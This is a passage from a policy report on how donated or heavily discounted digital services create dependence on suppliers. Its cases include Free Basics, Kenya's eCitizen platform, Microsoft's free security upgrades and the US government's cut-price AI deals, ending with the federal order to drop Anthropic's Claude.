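Free Basics kept spreading, although many observers thought India's ban had ended it. About 62% of the English-language news coverage Nothias counted from 2013 to 2019 was mainly about India, and only about 5% was mainly about Nigeria, the most covered African country. During the Indian dispute, Airtel's African subsidiary announced that it would launch Free Basics in all 17 of its markets. Much of the spread therefore followed from one company's decision, and pressure on governments to imitate one another isn't needed to explain it.

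Facebook's list of countries with Free Basics was out of date, so Nothias checked availability himself in July 2019. He used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a website treat a visitor as if they were in another country, to open the Free Basics address from nearly every African country. Where the service was available, the page confirmed it and named the operator. Elsewhere the address led to a general Facebook page. He found the service live in 28 countries, including Botswana, which Facebook did not list. It was no longer available in Congo, Morocco and Chad, although Facebook still listed all three, and Egypt had banned it. Adding these four countries to the 28 gives a total of 32 that had Free Basics at some point. Anyone with a VPN can easily repeat this check, but it cannot show how many people used the service, and Facebook had stopped releasing those figures.

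Nothias offers two explanations for the lack of opposition. One is that Facebook stopped running large publicity campaigns and worked more with civil society. In November 2015 Facebook and the Praekelt Foundation, a South African non-profit known for its mobile health services, set up a programme that helped 100 organisations put their sites on Free Basics, including the World Food Programme, African fact-checkers and children's charities. An organisation that reaches people through the platform has some reason not to oppose it, though Nothias does not show that any group kept quiet for that reason.

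The other explanation is that African digital rights groups had more urgent problems. Between 2014 and 2016, governments restricted internet access during about a third of the elections in sub-Saharan Africa. The Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime had planned to write an article against Free Basics in February 2016, but on election day her government blocked social media and mobile money, and she wrote about that instead.

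Both explanations are plausible, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between them and others. Nothias worked from public documents and had only one country with mass opposition to compare with the rest. Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa also had technology industries and active campaigners, so the presence of such people cannot have been enough by itself. African countries had no net neutrality rules in 2019, but neither did India when Facebook arrived. India's regulator relied on its existing powers over tariffs and on the terms of operators' licences. India also had an open consultation at the right moment.

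Some African groups did object. Organisations from Uganda, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were among the 67 that signed an open letter to Zuckerberg in 2015. Facebook then allowed sites on the platform to use encrypted connections, and the change of name addressed another of the letter's complaints. Without the threat of a ban, the complaints led only to these smaller changes, and Facebook kept its position as gatekeeper, which was the letter's main objection.

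A government's power to stop a service does not always benefit the people who use it. Egypt reportedly blocked Free Basics because Facebook refused to let the state monitor its users.

### What "free" users paid

In 2017, researchers for Global Voices tested Free Basics in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. They reported that it often did not work in the languages people spoke, and that it had little local content but many services from American and British companies. The tests needed phones, SIM cards and people who knew the local languages. They are a good model for a small audit, although a handful of testers in each country cannot represent millions of users.

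The Wall Street Journal reported a more serious fault in January 2022. Internal Facebook documents showed that users were paying for data in the company's "free" mode, which let people read text without charge but used paid data for photos and videos. Because of software faults, paid content also appeared without a proper warning, and operators deducted the cost from users' balances. The documents put the charges at about $7.8 million a month by the summer of 2021, including $1.9 million for users in Pakistan. Both figures are adjusted for local purchasing power, so the sums in ordinary dollars were smaller, but they were still large for people who had chosen the free mode because they were short of money.

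Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that it told people at sign-up that photos and videos would use data. It said it had largely fixed the problem, which affected some of its reminders.

Facebook's staff could estimate the total because they had data from every country, but a regulator could have found the fault with much less. It could have bought ten prepaid SIM cards, loaded each with the same credit, had somebody browse in free mode for an hour, and checked the balances afterwards. Individual customers would have found the fault harder to establish, because a prepaid balance also falls for other reasons, such as an app updating in the background. The regulator's test would not have required access to Facebook's code, and many tests of a donated chatbot don't require access to its code either.

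### Did the free sites lead people to the internet?

Research ICT Africa, a policy think tank, argued in a 2016 paper that zero-rating was a useful way for first-time users and people who limit their data use to get online. It also argued that zero-rating could help smaller operators win customers from the market leader, and that regulators should not ban it where it increases competition. Nothias points out that Airtel, Facebook's main partner, was usually not the largest operator in its African markets, so the competition argument fits Free Basics fairly well. India's ban applied to all operators, whatever their size.

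In 2015, Facebook claimed that half of the people who came online through Free Basics were paying for mobile data and using the wider internet within 30 days. It never published the data outsiders would need to check this. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how many of them paid because of Free Basics, since some would have bought data anyway.

The closest thing to an independent check of Facebook's claim is a 2016 survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a coalition of companies, governments and civil society groups. It included about 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries, and 88% of those who had used a zero-rated plan said they had been online before they used one. The survey tests the claim only indirectly, because it covers many kinds of zero-rating, relies on people's memory, and leaves out anyone who has never used the internet.

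If Free Basics users resembled the people in the survey, 88 of every 100 had been online before and 12 were new to the internet. If 50 of those 100 were paying for data a month later, at least 38 of the 50 had been online before they used Free Basics.

The operator's profit also depends on how many people buy data because of the free pages. Suppose the pages cost it 10 cents a month per user, or $10 for 100 users, and each person who starts to buy data brings in 40 cents. If all 50 paying users bought data because of the free pages, the operator earns $20, twice what it spent. If only the 12 newcomers did, it earns $4.80 and loses money, unless the offer also attracts customers from a rival. An operator could find out by launching the service in randomly chosen towns and comparing data sales there with sales in other towns. Facebook and its partners were well placed to run that experiment,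 and publishing the result would have given regulators better evidence than a forecast.

### Colombia's ruling, fourteen years after the law

Zero-rating law has moved towards the Indian position since 2016, although not everywhere. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2021 that zero-tariff options break the duty to treat traffic equally. In May 2025, in a case brought by three citizens, Colombia's Constitutional Court struck down a sentence in a 2011 law that let internet providers tailor offers to market segments without this counting as discrimination (Corte Constitucional, *Sentencia C-206/25*, 2025).

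The judges found that such offers steer people towards apps the operator has picked, and that users treat these apps as free although the price of the plan covers them. Defenders of the law said a ban would leave the poorest people offline, but the court found no conclusive evidence for this. It also said that zero-rated plans are often not the cheapest and sometimes raise the price of data, and that operators in countries with restrictions had responded with lower prices or free data for any site. The communiqué does not name the studies behind these statements, so a reader cannot judge them from it. The judges made clear that more evidence would not have changed the outcome, because they considered it discriminatory to offer poor people part of the internet on the ground that it was better than nothing.

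Three judges dissented. They said that the law permitted various kinds of plan, many of which did not restrict free expression, and that regulators should examine suspect plans individually. They also thought the ruling would hurt the poorest Colombians. At least one member of the public made the same complaint in a letter to several state bodies, according to the communications regulator's acknowledgement of the letter, *Respuesta a radicacion entrada No. 2025708808* (Comisión de Regulación de Comunicaciones, 2025).

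India issued its ban two months after the consultation paper and let existing packs continue for six months. In Colombia, operators had sold plans under the disputed sentence of the law for almost 14 years. The Constitutional Court therefore delayed the effect of its ruling until a year after it publishes the full text, giving operators time to redesign their plans and the legislature time to consider a new law.

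### Free chatbots with a phone plan

Mobile operators have since begun giving away AI subscriptions. In July 2025 Airtel offered all of its roughly 360 million customers in India a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search tool. In October its rival Reliance Jio began offering 18 months of Google's paid Gemini plan for free, at first to customers aged 18 to 25. OpenAI gave Indian users a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT subscription without going through an operator.

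These free chatbot subscriptions look much like Free Basics. An operator helps one supplier reach customers before they have formed a habit, and the supplier hopes they will pay later. Customers benefit more than they did from Free Basics because they receive a full product and keep access to the whole internet. The 2016 order probably does not cover these subscriptions. It forbids operators to charge different prices for data according to content, and a free subscription does not change the price of data as long as the chatbot uses up the customer's allowance like any other service. Rival chatbots still have to compete with a free one, the same disadvantage Indian start-ups complained of in 2015. The regulator would need a different rule, perhaps from competition law, to deal with that.

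Some government clerks will have used one company's chatbot on their phones for a year before their ministry chooses a system for its staff, and they will probably ask for the one they know.

### Who could object, and when

India could stop Free Basics because the people who objected had the skills to argue the case, a public body had the legal power to act and held an open consultation, and the operators depended on that body for their licences. No court, clinic or tax office ran on the service, so the losses from ending it fell on the operators, Facebook and the users who lost their free pages rather than on the state.

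A government that has accepted donated AI for its own staff is in a weaker position. If its data protection authority orders the supplier to stop, the government's own offices lose their tool, and they will probably complain first to the minister who signed the agreement. The authority may also be using the tool. The Indian case does not show that a regulator would act as firmly under those conditions. It is a better guide to AI that companies offer directly to citizens, such as the free subscriptions in Malta, where the state can regulate a service it does not use.

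The lesson about timing carries over most easily. India acted while few people relied on the service, so a ban was easy but rested on little evidence. Colombia acted after more than a decade, when it had studies to consult but a whole market to unwind. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown and hard to change once they are clear. A ministry offered a free AI system can ease the problem by trying it in one office, with tests and an end date, before connecting it to the ministry's records. The ministry then has some evidence while the system is still easy to refuse.

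## Kenya's eCitizen platform, paid for by a donor and run by a contractor

Kenyans use the eCitizen website to apply for passports, renew driving licences, register businesses and pay for these services. A development bank paid for its development and a private company built it. Unlike Free Basics, eCitizen delivers government services, so its history is a better guide to what happens when a state comes to rely on a system that somebody else runs.

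For a long time the main worry about such systems was that they would not work. In *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester estimated that 35% of e-government projects in poorer countries failed totally, meaning they never worked or were abandoned at once; 50% failed partially, meaning they missed major goals or had serious unwanted results; and 15% succeeded. These were informed estimates, not results from a random sample. In 2016 Deepak Mishra, a World Bank economist, estimated similar proportions, with about 30% total failures, 50 to 60% partial failures and fewer than 20% successes. His estimates may rest partly on the same evidence.

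eCitizen plainly works. Kenya's National Treasury, in *The Regulatory Impact Statement* (2026), counts more than 14 million registered users and about 550,000 visits a day. By Heeks's definition it would still be a partial failure, because of the trouble the government has had in controlling it, and it would share that label with systems that hardly anyone used.

### Two handovers

In November 2013 Kenya's president ordered that all payments to the government be digital, which led to the eCitizen portal. It opened in 2014 as a pilot with 41 services, according to The Star (2026), a Nairobi newspaper. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, financed the development and hired a Kenyan firm, Webmasters Kenya, to write and maintain the software. Nation's *State insists it owns eCitizen* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2017 the IFC handed the Treasury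 the contracts, source code, business case and handover notes.

On paper, the Treasury now had what it needed to run the platform or hire another firm to run it, but Webmasters went on running it. A copy of the source code, the program text that programmers write, is useful only to someone who can install it, connect it to banks and state registers, and control the administrator accounts. The copy also goes out of date as the contractor changes the live system, so code from 2017 would have been of limited use by 2023 unless the Treasury had kept it current.

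Webmasters had also hired Goldrock Capital to collect payments through M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service, although Goldrock had no contract with the government. Musau (2025) recounts in *‘We have all payment records’* that the government eventually removed Goldrock and put its payment number under the Treasury's control. Another private company, Pesaflow, took over, and some of its shareholders had worked for Webmasters' sister business.

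On 13 January 2023 Webmasters signed a second agreement, promising to hand over the platform to the government unconditionally. Nation reports that three principal secretaries, the top civil servants in their departments, signed for the state. According to Mwananchi, a Tanzanian newspaper, officials also told the firm's directors that a meeting with the president had resolved that Webmasters should transfer all its rights in the system and train government staff to run it. Kenya's auditors later found that the government still did not have full control of the platform.

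The platform offered 397 services at the handover. That year the government ordered all state services to take payment through eCitizen, and by July the platform carried more than 5,000. By August 2025 it carried 21,685, more than fifty times the number at the handover, which had not given the state control of the platform.

### The contract of May 2023

On 25 May 2023 the ICT Authority, the state's technology agency, signed a three-year support contract with Webmasters, Pesaflow and a third company, Olive Tree Media, which runs eCitizen's text-message and mobile services. *How three tech firms struck jackpot in e-Citizen deal* (Githinji, 2025) reports that the government would pay the three firms 50 million shillings to standardise the platform (130 shillings are worth about one US dollar) and 10 to 20 shillings per transaction, with lower rates at higher volumes. The government would also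 pay a yearly maintenance fee that rose with the number of services. The fee was 300 million shillings for 751 to 1,500 services and at least a billion for more than 6,500.

Under this pricing, each new service could move the government into a higher fee band, and it also made the platform harder to leave. Citizens paid a flat convenience fee of 50 shillings per transaction. If the platform handled three million transactions in a month and the contract's rate of 17 shillings applied to all of them, the firms would earn 51 million shillings of the 150 million collected in fees.

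The contract's termination terms alarmed members of parliament when they read them in April 2025. *e-Citizen platform at risk of collapse amid contract controversy* (Obuya, 2025) quotes a clause that let the suppliers "rescind, withdraw or otherwise uninstall all their proprietary infrastructure and resources" on termination "howsoever occurring". Read literally, this would apply even if the suppliers' own breach had ended the contract. Either side could end the contract unilaterally, according to the news site Mwakilishi.

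Capital FM's *Private developers could switch off eCitizen at will, House learns* also quotes a second clause, which required the government to indemnify the suppliers, that is, to cover their losses from claims over lost data, downtime or unavailability. If the suppliers removed their software, passport applications stopped for a month and a stranded traveller sued them, the state would have to pay.

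Under these two clauses, the outgoing supplier could take the system down before a replacement was ready without paying for the damage, which would add to the usual switching costs. In the financial year 2024/25, eCitizen collected 163.8 billion shillings, or about 450 million a day. Ten days without it would delay roughly 4.5 billion shillings in payments. Most of that money would arrive later, but people would have to wait for licences and visas. The threat could affect the government's decisions even if the firms never carried it out.

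How much the suppliers could remove depends on what belongs to them. If the handover agreements had given the state the software, the suppliers could take back only their own servers and tools, which is an ordinary right. Mwende (2025), in *Mwaura clarifies ownership of eCitizen amid questions*, reports that Webmasters owns the platform's software. The Treasury's principal secretary, Chris Kiptoo, says the government owns the platform under the 2023 handover. Both statements could be true if the government owns the website, the name and the data. Unless the two sides have agreed on a list of who owns which part, a court would have to settle ownership, possibly while the services were down. A buyer can avoid that risk by requiring the supplier to keep the service running until a successor takes over, but the clauses that journalists quoted contain no such duty.

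### What the auditors could see

Auditor-General Nancy Gathungu's special audit of eCitizen is dated March 2025 and reached parliament that August. Most accounts say it covered the three financial years from 2021/22 to 2023/24, although one article in The Star (2026) gives 2014 to 2025. Her staff also examined some earlier bank deposits, which may partly explain the difference.

Their main finding on ownership was that nobody could explain how the platform had ended up in the contractor's hands after the Treasury received it in 2017. They called the contractor's control "a single point of failure" and wrote that the state could not freely change the system, enforce security measures or ensure it followed the rules. They also found no formal data protection impact assessment, a study of risks to personal data that Kenyan law requires for risky systems. Belio Kipsang, the principal secretary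 responsible for eCitizen, had told parliament in April 2025 that his department carried out such assessments with the data protection regulator.

The auditors could not inspect the system properly. Nation reports that they worked from demonstrations, documents and interviews. They wrote that the Treasury had not arranged the access they needed to assess the security of the application, database and network. They also found no evidence that any independent party had checked the platform. In March 2026, one of Gathungu's directors told parliament's Public Accounts Committee, "We did not have access to the eCitizen platform". Kiptoo replied that he would like to know who had denied them access, "because that is not right."

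The auditors still learned a good deal from bank records, official notices and the platform's own revenue statements. A Pesaflow account at Equity Bank, which the Treasury had never approved for collecting revenue, had received about 6.24 billion shillings. Nearly all of it was in US dollars, and the deposits stopped before the 2023/24 financial year, according to Radio Generation's *Questions grow as Parliament’s Sh6.3 Billion eCitizen probe stalls* (2026). The auditors could not tell who ended up with the money because the bank did not supply the statements they asked for. Another 2.6 billion shillings in payments matched no invoice on the platform. The auditors also found that citizens had overpaid convenience fees by more than 2 billion shillings, because eCitizen charged a flat fee instead of the small proportional fee allowed by a 2014 notice.

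The evidence shows only that the auditors could not trace the 9 to 10 billion shillings that newspapers reported might be lost. Missing statements are consistent with theft, poor bookkeeping or funds still in an account. Kiptoo told the committee that the Treasury had frozen the accounts when it learned of them and withheld the money.

Official figures for the platform's revenue also conflict. In August 2025 Kiptoo told parliament that eCitizen had collected 88.7 billion shillings in 2023/24, but his ministry's impact statement, published in 2026, gives 100.8 billion for the same year. For 2022/23, Gathungu could not confirm receipts of 15.5 billion, about three quarters of the 20.1 billion that Kiptoo reported. One likely source of error is that the platform collects money automatically while officials transfer it to ministries by hand. In a later review of 206 billion shillings in transfers,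 Gathungu again found unreconciled differences, according to Mwanaspoti's *Gathungu raises doubts on Sh206bn cash transfers on eCitizen*.

Her first recommendation, as Tongola reported in *Hand over eCitizen platform to State* (2026), was that Webmasters hand over control unconditionally, as it had already promised. She also asked the government to train its own staff to administer and maintain the system, document and approve every change to it, and commission regular independent audits. She recommended that the Treasury write a legal framework for the platform and set up a committee to coordinate the agencies that run it. The training may matter most, since another handover to a ministry without administrators would probably end like the first.

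### The government's and the contractor's replies

The government says it owns eCitizen outright. Its spokesperson, Isaac Mwaura, said in April 2025 that the state buys technology services from many firms, including Oracle, the US software company that supplies its financial management system. He said eCitizen had been in a ten-year pilot phase while the government built capacity. Kiptoo assured a parliamentary committee that no third party could access the back end of the payment gateway, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya's eCitizen revenue hits $4.6m daily*.

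The comparison with Oracle is fair in that most governments run software they do not own, but it does not address the finding that Kenya's officials lacked administrative access to the system that collects their revenue. Kiptoo's assurance about the payment gateway may be correct, but the auditors could not check it.

Kiptoo also complained that the auditors had not shown him their final report or given him a chance to reply. An audit official answered that Kiptoo had attended the auditors' closing meeting and that some of his answers to parliament contradicted what he had told them. Kiptoo did accept one finding, the 2.6 billion shillings in unlawful convenience fees, and blamed system problems for the delay in correcting them (Thiongo, 2025, *Treasury, auditors clash over Sh9.4b e-Citizen platform probe*).

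David Kiprono, a founding director of Webmasters who handles the consortium's government relations, told Musau that his firms could trace every payment to a phone number, a service and an identity number. He said that they invoiced the government monthly, that its officials verified each transaction before paying, and that the open questions were for "the government side of things". According to Githinji, however, the contract gave the consortium the final authority to reconcile how much money the system had handled. That total also determined the firms' pay. Kiprono also said that the state had never funded eCitizen from its budget and that the convenience fee paid for its security licences, bandwidth and salaries.

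eCitizen has been better for its users, who can apply at any hour without travelling to an office. Yearly collections through the platform rose eightfold between 2022/23 and 2024/25. Much of that rise must come from the order to move all payments onto the platform, so it does not measure new revenue. Still, a central electronic record should make money easier to trace than paper receipts do.

### After May 2026

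The contract should have ended around 25 May 2026, three years after it was signed. That date is open to argument because Mwakilishi reports that the contract did not clearly state when it began or expired. The Public Accounts Committee had summoned the firms for 5 May, then moved the hearings to 12 May at the witnesses' request. More than a month later, the committee had not met again.

Neither side appears to have announced a renewal, a new supplier or a completed handover, and no shutdown followed. On 24 August, *From fraud to audit obstruction* (Odongo, 2026) still described private firms running the platform. In late November it was operating normally while the immigration department investigated reports of a data breach, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). The most likely explanation is that the same contractors stayed on under an extension or informal arrangement, but the public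 evidence does not confirm this. The platform's fourteen million users therefore do not know what terms now govern the system that holds their data.

Reports of a breach make those terms important. A private security firm in Miami relayed claims that hackers had taken about 740 gigabytes of data, including 600 gigabytes of identity documents and 40 of source code. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya’s eCitizen Platform Named in Unverified Data Breach Allegation*, found no official confirmation. If the claims are true, the hackers saw more of the system than Kenya's auditors did. If the 2023 indemnity also still applies, the state may have to cover claims against the suppliers for the loss.

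The Treasury's draft *Public Finance Management (E-Citizen System Management) Regulations, 2026* would have the Treasury itself host, administer and maintain eCitizen, which until then had operated under executive orders without a statute of its own. Every national and county body would have to put its services on the platform within twelve months. The draft sets up a steering committee, as Gathungu asked, and requires regular audits. But the Treasury would arrange the audits of a system it ran, and its principal secretary would chair the committee. The draft has no rule on who holds the source code or what an outgoing contractor must do.

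The Treasury's impact statement lists staff training in using the system and reconciling revenue, but none in administering it. Unless the Treasury trains administrators some other way, it could become eCitizen's legal operator and still need the same firms to run it.

### Contesting the platform and leaving it

Kenyan institutions have contested eCitizen, sometimes successfully. The Law Society of Kenya and a group of school heads challenged a rule requiring parents to pay school fees through the platform. The High Court declared the rule and its 50-shilling charge unconstitutional because the education ministry had not consulted the public properly. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to suspend that ruling while the government appealed, but President William Ruto said the policy would stay. The ruling limited what the government could require of citizens, but left the platform,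 the contract and the government's position towards its supplier unchanged.

The missing impact assessment is a stronger legal ground, since the High Court ruled against the Huduma card because of the same omission. Judges would find it harder to stop eCitizen, though, because thousands of services already depend on it, while the Huduma card was only beginning to reach the public.

Parliament needed more than two months to get the support contract from the technology department. Members then found that the ICT Authority's chief executive had signed it, but neither the department's principal secretary nor the Attorney-General had. After the special audit appeared, some members wanted the platform closed, according to People Daily. The suppliers had little reason to fear this, because the government could not have closed eCitizen without stopping its own services.

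Kenya's abilities to audit, contest and replace eCitizen therefore differ sharply. Its independent audit office could trace money through bank records but could not examine the software. Its courts and committees can contest a decision in public, but the committee's inquiry stalled before the firms had answered its questions. The government had no tested way to switch. It had already paid about 128 million shillings to settle a claim by a firm that said it had wrongly lost its contract on the platform. Cancelling the main contract could have led to a much larger claim and interrupted the service.

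The World Bank had more success enforcing its own rights against the same company. In June 2026 its sanctions board barred Webmasters and its director, James Ayugi, from Bank-financed projects for at least five years. The board found that the firm had misrepresented the availability of two experts for a project in Somalia and had obstructed the Bank's audit (Munde, 2026, *World Bank sanctions eCitizen director James Ayugi and his company*). The finding concerns Somalia and doesn't prove anything about eCitizen, but it does show the value of an audit right backed by a penalty. When the firm withheld documents, the Bank could bar it without interrupting any of the Bank's own services.

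### Liberia's identity database

In Liberia, a dispute with a supplier has kept the government from fully using its own data. The Nairobi firm Techno Brain won a $5.9 million contract to build the country's national identity system, and the government still owes it $1.7 million. The identity registry says that until it pays, it cannot fully use a database with the fingerprints and photographs of 640,000 people, according to Tech Labari's *What Liberia’s Stalled Rollout Says About Africa’s Controversies with Digital Identity Vendors* (2026), which draws on reporting by FrontPage Africa and New Narratives. President Joseph Boakai suspended the rollout in June 2025, citing technical anomalies, so the debt may not be the only cause. A committee was due to propose a new plan by April 2026 but had not published one when Tech Labari wrote. In 2020 the World Bank barred Techno Brain for 28 months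 over its conduct in an earlier Liberian project. The company has a reasonable claim to payment for its work, but because it also controls access to the data, Liberia must pay the bill or start again. Open-source identity software can help a government avoid that choice. A free AI licence creates no such debt at first, but a supplier that controls the accounts could cut off a ministry in the same way once it starts to charge.

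### How far the case applies to donated AI

Some of eCitizen's problems came from the government's own management rather than its dependence on a supplier. The government ran the platform without a statute, spread responsibility over several agencies and moved money by hand. A state-built system might have had the same missing records. The contractor's control made these faults harder to find and correct, but it is unclear from this case how much of the loss of oversight that control caused.

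In some ways Kenya started from a stronger position than a government with donated AI. The IFC gave it the source code, whereas the developer of a proprietary AI model normally keeps the code and the trained parameters. The contractor was Kenyan, so parliament could summon its directors and local courts could hear a dispute. The contractor also had current income to lose, unlike the supplier of a free licence. Odongo reports that the private firms earned 1.45 billion shillings from eCitizen in the year to June 2024.

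A chatbot may still be easier to audit than eCitizen. Payments pass through parts of eCitizen that outsiders cannot see, so the auditors needed access to the database. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot's answers, although this would not reveal what the supplier does with the ministry's data. An assistant that only drafts letters is also much easier to drop than a platform that collects revenue, but it becomes harder to drop as the ministry connects it to case files, payments and identity checks.

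## Free software and one-dollar AI for US government agencies

The US government has far more engineers, auditors and contract lawyers than Kenya's, and suppliers compete hard for its business. If a gift can still lock it in, a shortage of staff can't be the only cause. In the two US cases with the most evidence, federal agencies paid for Microsoft's security software after a free year, but several dropped an almost free AI model within days.

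### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In August 2021 President Joe Biden asked the heads of large technology companies to help defend federal agencies against hackers. Russian hackers had recently stolen data from several agencies in the SolarWinds attack, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. In November 2024 the non-profit investigative newsroom ProPublica published an account of what followed, drawing on interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer.

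Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 government licence, but the most advanced security tools came only with the G5 tier, which has a retail price nearly 60% higher. Under the offer, agencies got G5's security features free for up to a year, along with consultants who installed them and trained staff. The consultants prevented the slow uptake seen in an earlier free trial of a single Microsoft security tool, and they also made the upgrade harder to undo. A former sales leader said the aim was to get the software "installed, operational and connected" in time for renewal, and a Microsoft vice president asked for forecasts of which defence customers would then start to pay.

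According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 on renewal in 2022 or 2023. Many civilian agencies did the same. Suppose G3 costs $100 per user a year and G5 costs $160. An agency that takes the free upgrade for one year and then pays for G5 for three spends $580 per user, against $400 if it stays on G3 for all four years. It recovers the extra $180 only if it can cancel other security products that cost at least $45 per user a year.

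Microsoft's salespeople therefore urged agencies to cancel those products, which they called redundant. Executives at two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, told ProPublica they had lost federal business as a result. An agency that has cancelled its contracts with other suppliers has to buy and install their products again if it wants to leave Microsoft. The salespeople also expected the upgrades to increase agencies' use of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which charges customers for what they use.

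Microsoft replied that it had answered an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and needed the upgrade to meet its security goals. The agencies could all have renewed because they were locked in or because they were satisfied. The department had resisted G5 for years because of its price, but either the SolarWinds attack or the free year could have changed its mind. The forecasts suggest that Microsoft expected the free year to produce sales, although most of the former employees spoke anonymously and one who was named now works for Trellix.

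### Rules on gifts to the government

US law generally requires open competition for federal contracts and bars gifts from contractors. An agency may accept free services if both sides agree in writing that the agency will never pay for them, and Microsoft signed such agreements for its consultants' work. It treated the software as "a 100% discount" on agencies' existing contracts.

James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, told ProPublica that the free software might break the rule against gratuities, which usually concerns meals and personal gifts. He compared it to a carmaker lending an agency a fleet for a year in the hope of selling it the cars. He knew of no earlier case that had applied the rule this way. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, objected that the free services let the government bypass competition and then tied it to the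 same supplier for later purchases.

Microsoft at first said the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems. Tim Wu, then Biden's adviser on competition, said he only had a short, informal call with the company's president and approved nothing. Microsoft then corrected its statement. In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission was looking into Microsoft's bundling, according to Android Authority's *Microsoft faces FTC investigation for reeling in federal contracts with freebies* (2024). The next month Biden signed an order that ProPublica described as a response to the effects of the 2021 offer.

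All this scrutiny came after the agencies had renewed. A smaller government's use of a free product may get no scrutiny, because procurement law often applies only above a certain price.

### AI for a dollar or less

Starting in August 2025, the GSA negotiated a series of AI offers under OneGov, a programme meant to secure one set of prices for the whole federal government. GSA (2025) announced the OpenAI offer on 6 August, and offers from other companies followed within weeks.

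| Supplier | Announced in 2025 | Price per agency | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 August | $1 | one year |
| Anthropic | 12 August | $1 | one year |
| Google | 21 August | 47 cents | through 2026 |
| Meta (Llama models) | 22 September | free | none reported |
| xAI | late September | 42 cents | 18 months |

Meta's Llama is an open-weight model, so agencies could stop dealing with Meta and still keep the model. The other four suppliers control access to their models. The GSA kept the terms short so that no one model would dominate, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*. Agencies could also try several products at almost no cost, which Microsoft's offer had not allowed. An agency whose staff already use two chatbots will find it much easier to give up either of them.

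By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to an AI tool. The GSA later put the savings from its AI agreements at $1.4 billion across roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 each. If the GSA calculated this from list prices, the figure overstates what taxpayers gained, because few agencies would have bought a commercial licence for every employee. It is better evidence of the value of what the suppliers gave away.

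The OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. The GSA had described Google's as valid through 2026, presumably meaning the federal financial year, which ends that day. A month before the deadline, agencies still had no public plan for what would follow, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Customers of Google's product would have to renew at a price per user, according to a distributor's page. OpenAI subscriptions would not renew automatically, according to the OpenAI page, which protected agencies from an unexpected bill but meant they had to find the money or lose the tool. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he did not expect the price to stay at $1, but did expect suppliers to justify the new one with usage data.

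Tillipman argued in a March 2026 paper that agencies would have less bargaining power at renewal than during the promotion, and should use that time to secure terms and prepare to leave. She also cited federal purchasing rules that warn about suppliers who start by selling below cost. She thought these deals created little technical lock-in but strong habits. People build up projects and files in one assistant, and moving them is tedious. When an agency withdraws a tool, some staff may keep using it privately. In a Thomson Reuters survey, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved.

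### Paying for use instead of seats

The September 2026 agreement with OpenAI waived the licence fee and replaced the $1 price with charges for use. From 1 October agencies pay half the normal rate per token, a short piece of text, often part of a word, that AI companies use to measure usage. GSA set the term at 27 months, with no minimum order or spending commitment. The offer covers about 23 million people at all levels of government, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic has since agreed to the 40% discount described earlier.

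When an agency pays by use instead of for each user, or seat, its bill at renewal depends on how much its staff have come to rely on the system as well as on the price. An agency with 10,000 employees whose use would cost $20 a month each at the full rate pays $1.2 million a year under the new agreement. If the discount and the fee waiver both end on 31 December 2028 and nothing else changes, it will pay $4.2 million a year, made up of $2.4 million for use and $1.8 million for seats at the usual $15 a month. If its staff have tripled their use by then, the annual bill will rise from $3.6 million to $9 million. Lower token prices could offset some of this increase, but agents that work through long tasks use many more tokens than a person asking questions.

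Paying by use also has advantages for the agency. It pays nothing for unused accounts, and it can move one kind of work at a time to another supplier and compare the results. Sending half its work elsewhere would halve its payments to the supplier the same month, so its complaints should carry more weight than those of a ministry with a free licence. The agency will also have 27 months of usage records for the next negotiation, so it should know much better what it needs.

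Metered pricing requires someone to monitor use. GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. A ministry with a fixed annual budget and no one to do this could spend the year's money by August and then have to switch the service off. Unless it kept its own logs, it would also have to rely on the supplier's token count.

### The order to stop using Claude

The GSA's Anthropic offer was due to run until the end of September 2026, but the government stopped it in February because of a dispute at the Pentagon. Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first AI model approved for classified networks, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense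 Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept a similar term, and the company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the later court opinion.

The next day President Donald Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, as PBS reported. The GSA removed Claude from its main purchasing schedule and from USAi.gov, its platform for trying out AI models, and ended the $1 agreement the same day. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers that could endanger government systems. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the products removed within 180 days, by 2 September.

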